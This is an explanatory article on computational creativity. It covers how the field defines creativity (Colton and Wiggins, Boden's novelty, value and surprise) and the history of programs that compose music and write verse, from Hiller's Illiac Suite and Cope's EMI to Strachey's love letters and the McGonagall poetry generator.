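# Computational creativity: software that makes music, poetry and paintings, and why creativity is hard to define formally

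## What is computational creativity?

Computational creativity is the branch of artificial intelligence research in which people build programs that make music, poems, pictures, stories and jokes, and ask when such a program counts as creative. It draws on psychology, philosophy and the arts as well as computer science. Some researchers want programs that create on their own, some want better partners for human artists, and others use programs as models to study how people come up with new ideas. The field is much older than today's chatbots and image generators. The painter Harold Cohen began work on AARON, a program that draws, in the late 1960s. Researchers use the word *artefact* for any finished product of a creative process, such as a melody, a portrait or a pun.

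### A definition of the field

Colton and Wiggins, two of the field's British founders, defined computational creativity in *Computational Creativity* (2012), and their definition still shapes how the field describes itself. They call it a mixture of philosophy, science and engineering concerned with computer systems that take on "particular responsibilities" and so behave in ways "that unbiased observers would deem to be creative".

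A responsibility is a job that somebody has to do to make a work. In most computer art, the artist does nearly all of these jobs, such as picking the subject, deciding what counts as good and throwing away the failures. Colton and Wiggins ask how many of them the program does. It might develop its own measure of aesthetic quality, invent a new method of generating material, or write a commentary to go with the result. Photoshop does none of this, and few people would credit it with creative intent, however good the picture. Colton and Wiggins use this difference to separate their systems from what researchers in human–computer interaction call creativity support tools.

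In one of Colton's own projects, the decision about what makes a good skyline passed from the programmer to the software. His painting program, The Painting Fool, arranged hundreds of rectangles into a skyline like that of lower Manhattan. It bred many arrangements and kept those that scored best on a formula Colton had written. He then gave the ingredients of the formula to HR, a program that invents mathematical concepts, and HR produced ten scoring formulas of its own. One of them favoured the centre of the picture so strongly that the highest-scoring skyline had buildings standing on top of each other, and Colton and Wiggins concede that this is hardly Picasso.

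Colton and Wiggins specify unbiased observers because, they note, people tend to credit the programmer or the user, and a prior belief that machines cannot be creative affects how people judge what machines make. But Colton and Wiggins do not give the judges any criteria, and it is hard to tell a biased judge from a strict one without some independent idea of the right verdict. The Association for Computational Creativity (2026), which runs the field's annual conference, now refers to results or behaviours that "independent observers would consider creative". This condition is easier to satisfy, since a judge need only have no stake in the matter.

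Colton and Wiggins deliberately left value out of the definition. They assume that everyone in the field hopes for valuable work, and a definition that fixed the standard of value in advance would exclude a program that invented new standards and argued for them. They prefer to talk about the impact of a creative act. They also don't require a program to work as people do, because part of the appeal of machines is that they might create in ways that people can't.

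Computational creativity differs from the rest of AI, where researchers usually treat a task as a problem and look for the best solution. Colton and Wiggins think it is inappropriate to treat a sonata as the solution to a problem. They are also unimpressed by programs that only generate output. The poster for the field's 2012 conference carried the line "Scoffing at mere generation for more than a decade", and researchers who could not explain how their software evaluated its own output found it hard to get papers accepted.

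In practice, computational creativity has always overlapped with assistive software. Two sessions at the field's first conference dealt with creativity support (Ventura, Pease and colleagues, 2010, *Proceedings of the International Conference on Computational Creativity*). The call for the 2026 meeting, the Association for Computational Creativity's *Full Papers*, covers computers that are creative "in partnership with humans or as autonomous creators".

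### Novelty, value and surprise

Since the 1950s, psychologists have held that creativity requires originality and effectiveness, a view they now call the standard definition. Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, describe it as widely accepted but hard to turn into a score. In computational creativity, the two requirements are usually called novelty and value. Novelty is how far an artefact differs from what already existed in its context, and value is whatever makes it worth having there, such as beauty, interest or usefulness. Under this definition, a string of random notes isn't creative because it isn't worth hearing, even though it is almost certainly new. An exact copy of a Bach chorale isn't creative either, because it adds nothing new.

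Most of the field's remaining vocabulary comes from the British philosopher Margaret Boden. Her *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) uses two criteria for creativity, novelty and value. Her essay for general readers, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?*, published by the National Humanities Center, adds surprise and distinguishes three kinds. An idea can be surprising because it is improbable, like an outsider winning the Derby. It can also be surprising because it fits a familiar style, even though one had never noticed that the style allowed it. Or it can seem impossible until somebody has it.

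Boden did not try to classify value in the same way, because she thought it had too many meanings to count. She wrote that aesthetic values are hard to put into words, differ between cultures and change over time. She concluded that many disagreements about creativity are really about value. These difficulties are also part of why she thought it harder to get a program to judge pictures than to generate them.

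Boden calls an idea *P-creative*, for "psychological", if it is new to the person who has it, and *H-creative*, for "historical", if nobody has had it before. Every H-creative idea is also P-creative, but a child who works out for herself something that has been in textbooks for years is only P-creative. Historians care about who was first, but Boden focuses on P-creativity because she wants to explain how anyone has a new idea at all. P-creativity is also the fairer standard for a program. Boden repeats the AI pioneer Seymour Papert's warning against declaring AI a failure because it cannot match achievements that most people never reach either.

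Her best-known distinction is between three ways of arriving at something new, which correspond to the three sorts of surprise.

*Combinational creativity* puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. In Boden's example, Macbeth, sleepless with guilt, pictures sleep as a knitter repairing a ravelled sleeve. Sleep and knitting are both familiar, and the image works because the audience knows that knitting can mend clothes and that a night's rest can ease a worried mind.

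*Exploratory creativity* happens inside a *conceptual space*, the set of artefacts that the rules of a style allow. Artists can follow these rules without being able to state them. The space of noughts and crosses is so small that players have already made every possible move, while the space of possible sonnets or fugues is vast. A street artist who draws new portraits every day is exploring in Boden's sense, and may discover that her existing style can capture the hint of a smile better than she had realised.

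*Transformational creativity* changes the rules themselves, allowing things that the old rules excluded. Boden names Picasso as someone who could see the limits of a style and alter it. Cubism fits this description well because it gave up the single viewpoint of earlier painting.

Boden argued in 2009 that combination is the easiest of the three kinds of creativity for people, because memory makes associations unprompted, but the hardest for computers. Any program can pair ideas at random, but picking out the apt pairs takes a store of everyday and cultural knowledge that no program then had. Language models have since acquired much of that knowledge from enormous quantities of text, so this part of her argument is out of date.

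Boden admits that the line between exploring and transforming is not sharp. Any change of rule, however slight, permits something that was impossible before, so somebody has to judge whether the change is superficial. The Edinburgh AI researcher Alan Bundy found a deeper problem in an early version of her scheme, in which she dismissed producing new items from an existing space as "mere novelty". In *What is the difference between real creativity and mere novelty?* (1994), he pointed to automated theorem provers at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, which had settled open conjectures by brute force, sometimes running through millions of intermediate formulas. By Boden's test this was mere novelty, yet people would have called a human mathematician creative for the same proof. The test also fails in the other direction, because anyone can transform a mathematical theory by deleting one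 of its axioms, and nobody would be impressed.

Bundy proposed that the size and complexity of the space should count in judging creativity. He added that transformation is only generation at a higher level, where the products are rules, an idea Wiggins later formalized. Boden later conceded part of this by counting a new idea anywhere within a style as exploratory creativity.

### Four places to look

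Combination, exploration and transformation all concern how ideas arise, but creativity can also be studied in whoever has the ideas or in the public that receives them. In 1961 Mel Rhodes, an American education researcher, collected 40 definitions of creativity and 16 of imagination and found four strands in them, which he called person, process, product and press (the surrounding environment). Jordanous (2016), in *Four PPPPerspectives on computational creativity in theory and in practice*, applied the scheme to machines, replacing "person" with "producer" so that a program could fill the role.

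A researcher studying a program that writes sonnets could ask whether it has anything like curiosity or taste, how it composes a sonnet, whether the sonnets are any good, or how readers respond and whether their response ever changes what the program does. The answers may conflict. A dull procedure can produce a fine poem, and readers who admire the poem may withdraw their praise when they learn how it was made. The standard definition suits the study of products, while Colton and Wiggins's definition focuses on behaviour and observers, which gives most of the weight to process and social setting. Two researchers can therefore agree on every fact about a program and still disagree about whether it is creative.

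Jordanous reviewed the 41 papers at the field's 2015 conference to see how broadly they covered creativity. She found that 26 dealt with products, 26 dealt with processes, 27 mentioned the environment, and 21 considered the producer. These figures are generous because she counted any paper that touched on a topic. By her account, nearly three-quarters of the papers at the previous year's conference did not mention social or interactive aspects of creativity.

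### Lovelace, Jefferson and Turing

People were arguing about whether a machine could create anything a century before they had a computer to test. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published her translation of Menabrea's *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*, an account of a general-purpose mechanical computer that Babbage designed but never finished. In the long notes she added, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do only what people know how to order it to do. Yet she also imagined that, given a suitable way to express the relations between pitched sounds, it might compose "elaborate and scientific pieces of music", an idea since explored with the web-based tool *Numbers into Notes*. Lovelace evidently did not doubt that a machine could produce music, only that it would deserve the credit. The most common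 modern version of her objection, that all the creativity lies in the programmer, is also about credit.

In a 1949 lecture, *The mind of mechanical man*, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said he would not accept that machine equals brain until a machine could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. Alan Turing, who was then working on the Manchester computer, told *The Times* that he did not think one could "even draw the line about sonnets", though he conceded that another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine. The Humanist Discussion Group, a scholarly mailing list, has reprinted his reply.

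Turing (1950) gave Jefferson a fuller answer a year later. He argued that, on Jefferson's view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and that the same goes for other people. Rather than argue about this for ever, we politely assume that everyone thinks. Turing then imagined an oral examination of a machine that has written a sonnet comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether a spring day would do as well, and the machine replies that the line wouldn't scan. It says that a winter's day would scan but nobody wants to be compared to one, and it keeps to this answer when the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that could keep this up "an easy contrivance", and he expected most people who argued from consciousness to give up the argument. Language models can now discuss their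 own verse in this way, but people still make the argument from consciousness.

Some of Turing's answers to Lovelace are stronger than others. He granted that she had no evidence of machines originating anything. But the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any digital machine that had this ability, if such a machine is possible. He also asked how people can be certain that their own original work did not simply grow from what their teachers had taught them. Finally, he reported that machines often surprised him, mainly because he had been careless in working out what they would do.

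Turing's reply that machines often surprise him has some merit, though it looks weak and he expected a critic to attribute the surprise to a creative act of his own. Knowing a set of rules does not mean knowing all their consequences, which he thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially likely to forget. In Boden's terms, someone can know every rule of a style and have little idea what is in its conceptual space.

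Boden's reply to Lovelace draws on Cohen, who calls himself a first-class colourist and AARON a world-class one. She accepts that a computer can do only what its program enables it to do, but argues that this is very different from the programmer telling it what to do. She also divides Lovelace's objection into four questions. She answers yes to whether computational ideas can help to explain human creativity, and gives a guarded yes to whether a computer could appear to be creative and whether it could appear to recognise creativity. She thinks a computer probably could not really be creative, but considers that question beside the point for someone trying to understand human minds.

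In a commentary on Boden's book, Selmer Bringsjord said he thought her fourth answer undermined her first. He argued that an author of sophisticated fiction must take up the characters' points of view, and that only a conscious being has a point of view. A program without a point of view would then tell us little about how *Hamlet* was written. The field has mostly sided with Boden. Colton and Wiggins ask only what observers would consider creative, and treat consciousness as outside the scope of simulation.

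### Workshops and conferences

The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer school, which gave AI its name, listed creativity among the aims. Little came of this for decades. Individual programs appeared, but no common theory or method connected them. When Boden included a chapter on creativity in her 1970s book *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Man*, some observers thought it out of place. Colton and Wiggins accept that postponing such a difficult subject may have been sensible, but they also suspect that some people in AI thought creativity was the one thing machines could not do.

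Regular events began in 1999 as symposia and workshops attached to larger conferences. Two series merged in 2004 into the International Joint Workshop on Computational Creativity, which first met independently in London in 2007. The International Conference on Computational Creativity (ICCC) replaced it in January 2010, meeting in Lisbon and accepting 33 of 53 papers. In their preface, Ventura and colleagues warned that participants would probably not settle, or even address, the question of how to define creativity.

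The seventeenth ICCC met in Coimbra, Portugal, from 29 June to 3 July 2026. According to the Association for Computational Creativity, it had 84 registered attendees, 27 full papers and 38 short ones, and a celebration of Boden. That is a small gathering, considering how many people now make pictures and songs with generative AI. The boom has brought the field more papers, and in the association's *Workshops* programme, the organisers of a session on theory warned that the growing volume of applied work can crowd out theirs, because reviewers struggle to find time to check proofs and tend to expect measurable performance from papers that aren't about performance.

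## How did programs compose music by rule?

Composers wrote down procedures for producing music long before machines could carry them out. In 1757 the German theorist Johann Kirnberger published a game for composing minuets and polonaises by chance, and similar games became popular across Western Europe. The most famous one is attributed to Mozart, though his authorship is uncertain.

To build a sixteen-bar piece, the player throws two dice for each bar, looks up the total (2 to 12) in a table, and copies out the bar of music whose number is listed there. Eleven possible totals for each of sixteen positions require 176 ready-made bars. There are 11 to the power of 16 possible pieces, or 45,949,729,863,572,161 (Cope, *Recombinant Music*).

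The pieces make sense because the composer wrote the candidates for each bar so that each could follow any candidate for the bar before it. All the musical judgement went into the table, and the dice add only variety. But nobody, including the person who devised the game, has heard more than a small fraction of the possible pieces. The game illustrates Turing's point that someone can know a set of rules without knowing everything that follows from them.

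In 1969 the composers Lejaren Hiller and John Cage used a computer program based on this game to produce most of the harpsichord solos in their piece *HPSCHD*, according to the University at Buffalo Libraries' *Lejaren Hiller Resources*. By then Hiller had been composing with computers for more than a decade.

### Random notes and the rules of counterpoint

In the mid-1950s Hiller worked in the chemistry department at the University of Illinois, where he wrote programs that modelled rubber molecules. Such a program can treat a molecule as a path that wanders at random but cannot return to a point it has already occupied. Hiller realised that a melody is also a path, through pitch and time, and that rules of composition could replace the rules about space. In a recollection held by the University at Buffalo Libraries, he calls the music project a "bootleg job" that he and Leonard Isaacson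 did at night on the Illiac, the University of Illinois's computer. In 1957 they published the score of the *Illiac Suite*, for string quartet, which most historians regard as the first score composed by an electronic computer.

In *Experimental Music* (1959), Hiller and Isaacson describe how they numbered the fifteen white notes of two octaves from 0 to 14, had the computer produce random whole numbers, and tested each one against the rules. Because a computer can only follow instructions, they needed a procedure for producing numbers that look random. Their worked example starts with the fraction 0.2718. Multiplying it by 7 gives 1.9026, so the first number is 1. Multiplying the remainder, 0.9026, by 7 gives 6.3182, so the next number is 6. Repeating this step produces the sequence 1, 6, 2, 1, 4.

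Their first melodies had to begin and end on middle C, stay within an octave, and avoid leaps of a seventh or a tritone, an awkward interval of three whole tones. If a note broke a rule, the program threw away the whole melody and started again. This worked for melodies of three or four notes, but the success rate fell as the melodies grew towards twelve notes, and every additional rule would have lowered it further.

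Hiller and Isaacson therefore changed the program so that it rejected only the offending note and drew another. If fifty draws failed, it erased the piece and started again. They thought this was closer to how a composer works, trying notes until one fits and erasing finished work only when none does. They did not have the program try the available notes in a fixed order because that would have favoured the earlier ones.

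For the second movement, Hiller and Isaacson used counterpoint, the craft of combining independent melodies. Johann Joseph Fux had set out its rules in a 1725 textbook based on the music of the sixteenth-century composer Palestrina. For example, a leap in a melody must be followed by a step or a repeated note, and two voices may not move in parallel fifths or octaves. The movement opens with random white notes, and each section adds a few more rules until the harmony is close to textbook counterpoint. Hiller and Isaacson pointed out that a human composer would find this hard to do by hand, because it means obeying some rules while leaving everything else to chance.

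Hiller and Isaacson sampled the computer's output for the Illiac Suite impartially instead of picking the best results. For part of the first movement, they took every tenth melody it produced. They described the suite as a research record, "a laboratory notebook". They did choose the tempos, the instruments and the order of the sections, but the impartial sampling of the notes makes the suite better evidence of what the method usually produces than a selection of the best results would be.

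### Markov chains

The last movement of the suite doesn't use trial and error. Hiller and Isaacson based it on the *Markov chain*, a random sequence in which the probability of each item depends only on the item just before it. A chain with three notes needs a table like this one:

| Current note | Next note C | Next note D | Next note G |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
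| G | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Each row adds up to 1. To generate a phrase starting on C, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.2 gives another C, a number from 0.2 to 0.7 gives D, and anything higher gives G. If the draw is 0.45, the next note is D. The program then uses the D row, where a draw of 0.81 gives G. In the G row, a draw of 0.30 gives C.

The phrase is C-D-G-C. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its three moves, 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12, which makes it the most likely of the 27 possible four-note phrases starting on C. A composer can write the table of probabilities by hand, as Hiller and Isaacson did, or fill it in by counting how often each note follows another in existing music.

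A chain like this can give a melody a characteristic local flavour. But after a G, the probabilities for the next note are the same whether the phrase has just begun or ought to be ending, and even if G has already sounded ten times. The opening note also soon has little effect, since four moves after the start, the chance of a C is about 38 per cent whichever of the three notes came first. The melody will therefore return to its opening theme, build towards a climax or answer one phrase with another only by accident.

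One remedy is to let each choice depend on several previous notes, but the table of probabilities then grows very quickly. With fifteen possible notes and a memory of three, it needs 50,625 entries. Three notes is still a tiny part of a sonata whose main theme may return a hundred bars later. Hiller and Isaacson doubted that lengthening the memory alone would produce recognisable musical structure.

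In their own chain music, the choice at each step was an interval, the distance from one note to the next. They gave a repeated note a weight of 13, an octave 12, and so on down to 1 for a tritone. The weights add up to 91, so the major third, with a weight of 9, came up about a tenth of the time. A second set of weights favoured small steps over large leaps. The program never tested and rejected notes, so it was fast and simple, but once a melody had reached F sharp, nothing in the weights favoured a return to C.

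Hiller and Isaacson fixed this in the closing bars by choosing the notes on strong beats in relation to a reference note instead of the previous note. They moved the reference from C to F to G and back to C, six bars at a time. They also subtracted 1 from every weight every two bars, until the only move left was to repeat a note. The music therefore settles on C, following an overall shape that they designed themselves.

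Hiller and Isaacson did not claim that the Illiac computer was creative. They thought random choice gave it at best "a very primitive sort of unpredictability", and people still had to supply all the musical principles. They also suspected that people stop calling a process creative once somebody has analysed it well enough to program it.

### CHORAL

Three decades later, Kemal Ebcioğlu attempted a much harder style. Bach harmonised more than 300 Lutheran hymn tunes, or chorales, by adding alto, tenor and bass parts beneath the melody, and music students still learn harmony by trying to do the same. *An Expert System for Harmonizing Chorales in the Style of J.S. Bach* (Ebcioğlu, 1990) describes his program, CHORAL, which harmonises chorales using about 350 rules.

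Ebcioğlu wrote the rules in a form of first-order logic, a notation for exact statements about "all" or "some" members of a set. A ban on parallel fifths, for instance, would read roughly: for every pair of neighbouring chords and every pair of voices, if the voices are a fifth apart in the first chord and both move, they are not a fifth apart in the next. The rules describe the chorale from several viewpoints, including its sequence of chords and the melodic line of each voice, so a chord that works as harmony may still fail because it gives the tenor a dull or clumsy melody.

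CHORAL uses generate-and-test, producing candidates and keeping those that pass, but it recovers from failure better than the Illiac program did. Ebcioğlu explains the principle with the puzzle of placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. A program can place one queen per row until it reaches a row with no safe square, then go back to its most recent choice and try the next alternative there. Programmers call this backtracking. In a chorale, a chord that seemed harmless may make a proper ending impossible several beats later, and the program then undoes some of its work instead of starting the piece again.

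Many harmonisations that pass every test are boring, so Ebcioğlu added a large number of heuristics, rules of thumb that steer the search towards more musical options. The strict rules define a conceptual space, in Boden's sense, and the heuristics encode musical taste within it.

A composition teacher at Columbia University said in the Los Angeles Times' *Researcher Uses Bits, Bytes and Bach for Program of Note* that if the computer were taking the course, "I would give it an A". But the program needed 350 handmade rules to cover one kind of piece by one composer, and it could do nothing else. Researchers soon tried to avoid this labour by having programs learn from examples. In *HARMONET*, for instance, Hild, Feulner and Menzel (1991) trained a neural network on about a dozen Bach chorales.

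### Experiments in Musical Intelligence

David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, also looked for an alternative to the rules, but he used the scores themselves. He began in 1981, when he was stuck on an opera commission and hoped a computer could help, according to *David Howell Cope*, a University of California Academic Senate memorial published after his death on 4 May 2025. He first planned to model his own style, but found he was too close to his music to define that style.

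Cope then wrote a rule-based program to compose chorales in the style of Bach. Pacific Standard's *Triumph of the Cyborg Composer* reports that after a year, the program's work was about as good as a C student's. It connected the chords correctly, but the music was lifeless. Cope decided this was partly because Bach sometimes broke the rules and the program never did. He spent months entering about 300 chorales into a database, and wrote a new program to cut them up and put the pieces together in a different order. This became Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI.

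EMI has to work out which fragments can replace one another. When Cope divided passages from two Mozart sonatas into single beats and recombined them at random, the result was gibberish. The dice game avoids this because its author designed the bars to be interchangeable, which Mozart did not do in his sonatas.

David Cope's program EMI starts by looking for *signatures*, short patterns that recur in several works by the same composer. Composers vary their own phrases, so exact matching would miss most signatures. The program therefore compares the intervals between notes. The melodies in two neighbouring bars of a Mozart sonata share fewer than half their pitches, but their intervals in semitones are 0, −1, 1, 4, −3, 1 and 0, −1, 1, 3, −2, 1. The bars match if the program lets each interval differ by one semitone. If the program allows too much difference, it accepts ordinary scraps of melody,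 but if it allows too little, it misses real signatures. Cope found that signatures usually last two beats or more and tend to come near the ends of phrases, so EMI keeps them whole and in their original positions.

Next, the program labels the other fragments by their role in the harmony. The main labels are *tonic*, for the home chord, and *dominant*, for the chord that most strongly leads back to it. Finer labels record details such as where in a phrase the fragment came from. The program puts fragments with the same label into the same pool.

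To compose, EMI uses the sequence of labels from one of the original works as a template and fills each position with a fragment from the matching pool. It then shifts fragments up or down in pitch so that the melody moves smoothly and the accompaniment stays in a sensible range. Cope borrowed this technique from programs that produce English sentences by putting stored phrases into grammatical patterns.

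The template supplies the long-range order that a Markov chain lacks. A real composer has already worked out where a phrase should return and where the piece should end, so EMI does not have to. For one imitation Mozart sonata movement, Cope specified the pattern of repetition and contrast himself.

### Could listeners tell the difference?

The best-known test of EMI took place at the University of Oregon in October 1997. The pianist Winifred Kerner played three pieces in the style of Bach: one by Bach, one by EMI, and one by her husband, Steve Larson, who taught music theory at the university. The audience was asked to identify the composers, and took EMI's piece for the Bach and Larson's for the computer's. *Music by the numbers* (Johnson, 1997) reported that this hurt Larson.

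Douglas Hofstadter, the Indiana University cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, ran similar tests in his lectures and describes them in *Sounds Like Bach*. He played a few short two-voice pieces, told the audience that at least one was by Bach and at least one by EMI, and asked for a vote. Usually about two thirds picked the genuine Bach, and the mistakes did not all come from the less sophisticated listeners. At the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York, he used two mazurkas, one by Chopin and one by EMI, and nearly all of the composition and theory teachers took EMI's for the Chopin.

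If listeners could hear no difference between the two pieces, their votes would split about evenly. Two thirds of Hofstadter's usual audiences chose correctly, so they could hear some difference. The Eastman teachers apparently heard one too, since nearly all of them voted the same way, but they mistook EMI's piece for Chopin's. EMI is designed to keep the patterns that recur across a composer's works, which may make its imitations sound more typical of Chopin than a particular piece by Chopin does.

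These were all public demonstrations, not controlled experiments. The audiences heard very few pieces, and Hofstadter gives rough fractions instead of exact counts. Unlike Hiller and Isaacson's pieces, the EMI pieces were not a fair sample. Cope says in *Facing the Music* (1999) that he usually rejected output that leaned too obviously on existing works. Later researchers have asked listeners to rate computer music on separate scales, such as melody and rhythm.

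The performance also affects how people judge the music. Stephen Smoliar, in *Computers Compose Music, But Do We Listen?*, argued that EMI's music succeeded because good musicians performed it. Cope recorded the album *Bach by Design* on a computer-controlled piano so that people could hear exactly what the program had composed. He told the Computer History Museum that the first three reviews complained that it sounded stiff. At Oregon, Kerner played all the pieces, so listeners were not comparing a human performance with a mechanical one, though she presumably knew which piece was her husband's.

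Listeners' beliefs about a piece can also change what they hear. Cope told Pacific Standard that a chemistry professor attended a concert of music by Emily Howell, Cope's later program, without knowing that a computer was involved, and called it one of the most moving experiences of his musical life. Six months later, at a lecture about the program, the professor heard a recording of the same concert and said he could tell at once that a computer had composed it, and that it had no heart or soul. This is Cope's own story about one man, but it is the kind of bias that Colton and Wiggins had in mind when they asked for unbiased observers.

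### Hofstadter's dismay

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter predicted that programs would not produce new kinds of beauty for a long time, and ridiculed the idea of a cheap music box turning out pieces that Chopin or Bach might have written. In 1995 he came across one of EMI's mazurkas in a book by Cope and played it through on his piano. He noticed a few glitches, but the piece sounded nostalgic and a little Polish to him, did not seem plagiarised, and left him "truly shaken".

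The method bothered him as much as the music. He summed it up as "chop up; reassemble", and admitted that he would have paid it little attention if he had only read about it. He had long believed that people are machines of a kind, but it troubled him that something so much simpler than a brain might produce music that moved him deeply. If it could, he thought, then Chopin, all music, or the human mind was shallower than he had supposed.

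That conclusion leaves out EMI's database. EMI combines a simple program with a large stock of Chopin's own mazurkas, and whatever Chopin put into his phrases may survive when the program rearranges them. A moving imitation is therefore weak evidence of how simple a mind could have written the originals. It does show that listeners can be moved without a composer who felt anything at the time, whereas Hofstadter had taken music to be a message from one soul to another. Cope was untroubled by this and wrote that if he heard a soul in the music, it was his own.

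### Imitation and recombination

The most common complaint about EMI was that it produced pastiche. The reviewer Jim Aikin called the results bad Mozart and did not believe that any program could produce good Mozart. The objection applies to all the programs described here that imitate a known style. The counterpoint rules for the *Illiac Suite* came from Fux, and CHORAL's rules came from Bach's chorales. EMI can continue an existing style, but it cannot make the kind of change that Boden calls transformational.

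Cope replied that composers have always quoted themselves and one another. "Nobody's original," he told Pacific Standard. He thought that composers subconsciously slice up the music they have heard and piece it together in new ways, and that their skill lies in the size of the fragments and how elegantly they join them. He had traced phrases in famous works back to earlier composers, and asked how else a style could have lasted for centuries.

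This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that borrowing rules out creativity, but it is weaker as a full account of composing. Finding old phrases in a new work shows that the composer borrowed them, but not that he did nothing else. A full account also has to explain why styles change as well as why they last. Human composers also choose what to listen to and which of their attempts to keep. Cope did both for EMI, and he concluded, by a process of elimination, that he was the composer of its works.

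Cope wrote the program Emily Howell to try to get beyond known styles. He fed it mostly EMI's scores, so its material was a mixture of many composers, and then exchanged phrases with it at the keyboard. He answered yes or no to what it offered, and the program strengthened or weakened its links between musical ideas in response. Cope said the results sounded like none of the sources and contained ideas he would never have had, but his own judgements had shaped them.

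## How did programs write poems and paint pictures by rule?

In 1677, eighty years before Kirnberger's musical dice game, a mathematician named John Peter published a similar method for poetry. His booklet let people who knew no Latin write Latin hexameters, the metre of Virgil's *Aeneid*. The reader chose any six digits and used each one to look up a word in a table. Peter had picked the nine words in each table so that every combination would scan and be grammatical, which allowed 531,441 different lines.

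### The Latin Verse Machine

John Clark, a printer and inventor from Somerset, spent thirteen years turning this idea into a machine he called the Eureka. *John Clark's Latin Verse Machine* (Sharples, 2023) reconstructs how it worked. In 1845 visitors to the Egyptian Hall in London paid a shilling to watch it play the national anthem and compose a line of Latin in about a minute. One of its lines was *Impia verba domi conjungunt crimina mala*, roughly "wicked words at home connect evil crimes".

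The cabinet contained six drums, one for each word of the line. Rows of wires stuck out from each drum, and each row spelled a word, with the length of each wire standing for a letter. A weight set the drums spinning, and they stopped at unpredictable positions, which determined every word of the verse. Then 47 wooden staves, each with the alphabet written down its front, slid down until they hit the wires. A long wire stopped its stave near A, and a short one let it fall towards Z. Spectators saw letters flicker past in small windows until the verse appeared, as if the machine were composing it.

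The drums held 15, 16, 16, 18, 19 and 20 words, which makes 26,265,600 possible lines. Running day and night at a line a minute, the machine would need about fifty years to show them all. Every line has the form adjective, noun, adverb, verb, noun, adjective, so no spin could produce a line with the wrong grammar. Clark also gave all the words on a drum the same rhythm, apart from a few slips.

A correspondent named Nuttall wrote to the *Athenaeum* magazine that the Eureka was "little better than a mere puzzle", because a schoolboy could write the words on slips of paper, sort them into six piles and draw one from each. Clark replied that his machine worked with letters, not ready-made words, so its principle could go much further. The wires did make it possible to change the vocabulary, but Nuttall was right about the verses, since his slips would have produced the same ones.

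Clark wrote that each verse was "conceived in the mind of the machine" when the drums came to rest, though he added that the machine had no intentions and no consciousness of its own existence. Clark had chosen the words, the grammar, the metre and the gloomy tone. That left only the choice among the 26 million combinations, which depended partly on friction and temperature. The machine could not reject a bad line. In a letter to his sister, Clark imagined a second machine that would make new verses from about a hundred of the first machine's verses, much as Cope later fed EMI's scores to Emily Howell.

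### Love letters from Manchester

In the summer of 1952 Christopher Strachey, a schoolmaster turned programmer, wrote a program that composed love letters on the computer at Manchester University. Wardrip-Fruin calls it the first known experiment in digital literature. According to Link's *There Must Be an Angel*, the letters appeared on the computer department's notice board from August 1953 to May 1954, signed "M.U.C." for Manchester University Computer.

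Strachey used only two types of sentence apart from the greeting and the ending. The longer one was "My (adjective) (noun) (adverb) (verb) your (adjective) (noun)", and the program filled the gaps with words picked at random from lists of suitable ones. One result was "My sympathetic affection beautifully attracts your affectionate enthusiasm."

If each of the six gaps can be filled with any of 20 words, there are 20⁶, or 64 million, possible sentences. Reading them all, at one every ten seconds without sleeping, would take about 20 years. The programmer has to supply only four lists, or 80 words, because the adjective and noun lists can each fill two gaps. Doubling the length of every list multiplies the number of sentences by 64. According to Columbia University Libraries, Strachey's program used about 70 words and could produce around 300 billion different letters.

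A program can therefore easily produce novel text, if novel only means that nobody has seen the exact text before. A reader who has seen ten of these letters has a good idea of the rest. Strachey called the scheme "almost childishly simple", and the joke is his. He decided to treat a love letter as a form to fill in and took the words from a thesaurus, and the program only selected which endearment went where.

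### McGonagall

A program that can easily produce millions of new texts needs some way to tell which are worth keeping. Boden had suggested that poetry might be easier for computers than prose, because readers of poetry are willing to do much of the interpretive work. Manurung, Ritchie and Thompson reply in *Using Genetic Algorithms to Create Meaningful Poetic Text* that on this argument any random text could pass for a poem. They wanted a definition that a program could fail to meet, so for their purposes a poem must be grammatical, convey a message and have a regular metre.

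The poetry program McGonagall uses a *genetic algorithm*, a form of generate-and-test modelled on natural selection. It keeps a population of 40 texts. In each of 500 rounds, it scores every text, then makes new ones by changing some at random and swapping phrases between others. High-scoring texts are more likely to be used to make new ones, and the best fifth survives each round. Most of the random changes are useless, but the program keeps building on the few that help.

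McGonagall stores each text as a tree of phrases and adds, removes or exchanges branches only where the grammar allows, so every text in the population is grammatical. It scores each text's metre and meaning separately, from 0 to 1.

For metre, the program turns a text into a string of stressed syllables, unstressed syllables and possible line breaks, then finds the way to convert it into the target pattern with the lowest total penalty. The penalty is 1 for adding a missing unstressed syllable, 3 for a missing stressed one and 10 for a missing line break. Manurung and his colleagues tried the measure on Hilaire Belloc's comic poem "The Lion". The poem scored only 0.79 against its own idealised pattern, because Belloc varied the rhythm. "John loves Mary" scored 0.26, and a sentence of academic prose of about the right length scored 0.54.

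The score for meaning depends on how well the facts in a text match a list given to the program in logical notation: there is an African lion, it dwells in a waste, and it has a big head and a very small waist.

When the program scored only metre, it ignored rhyme but produced text with a flawless limerick rhythm, including the lines "An expense is a waist. A lion, he dwells in a dish." When it scored only meaning, it got almost every detail right, but in flat prose that began "An african lion, who has a very small waist".

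To get both rhythm and meaning, the researchers then averaged the two scores, and the best result in ten runs was 0.83. One text kept the rhythm perfectly by adding filler lines such as "Its head will be rare". Another conveyed nearly all the facts but had faults in its metre. The original wording of the facts had 22 syllables and a limerick has 34, so the program had to add 12 syllables without any more facts to convey.

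A poet in that position can think of something else to say, but McGonagall could not. Its authors had fixed the message, the verse form, the 134-word vocabulary and both scoring rules, and the program decided how to arrange the words. Manurung and colleagues acknowledge that their second score measures faithfulness to a given message, which is narrower than meaningfulness.

### Poems from the newspaper

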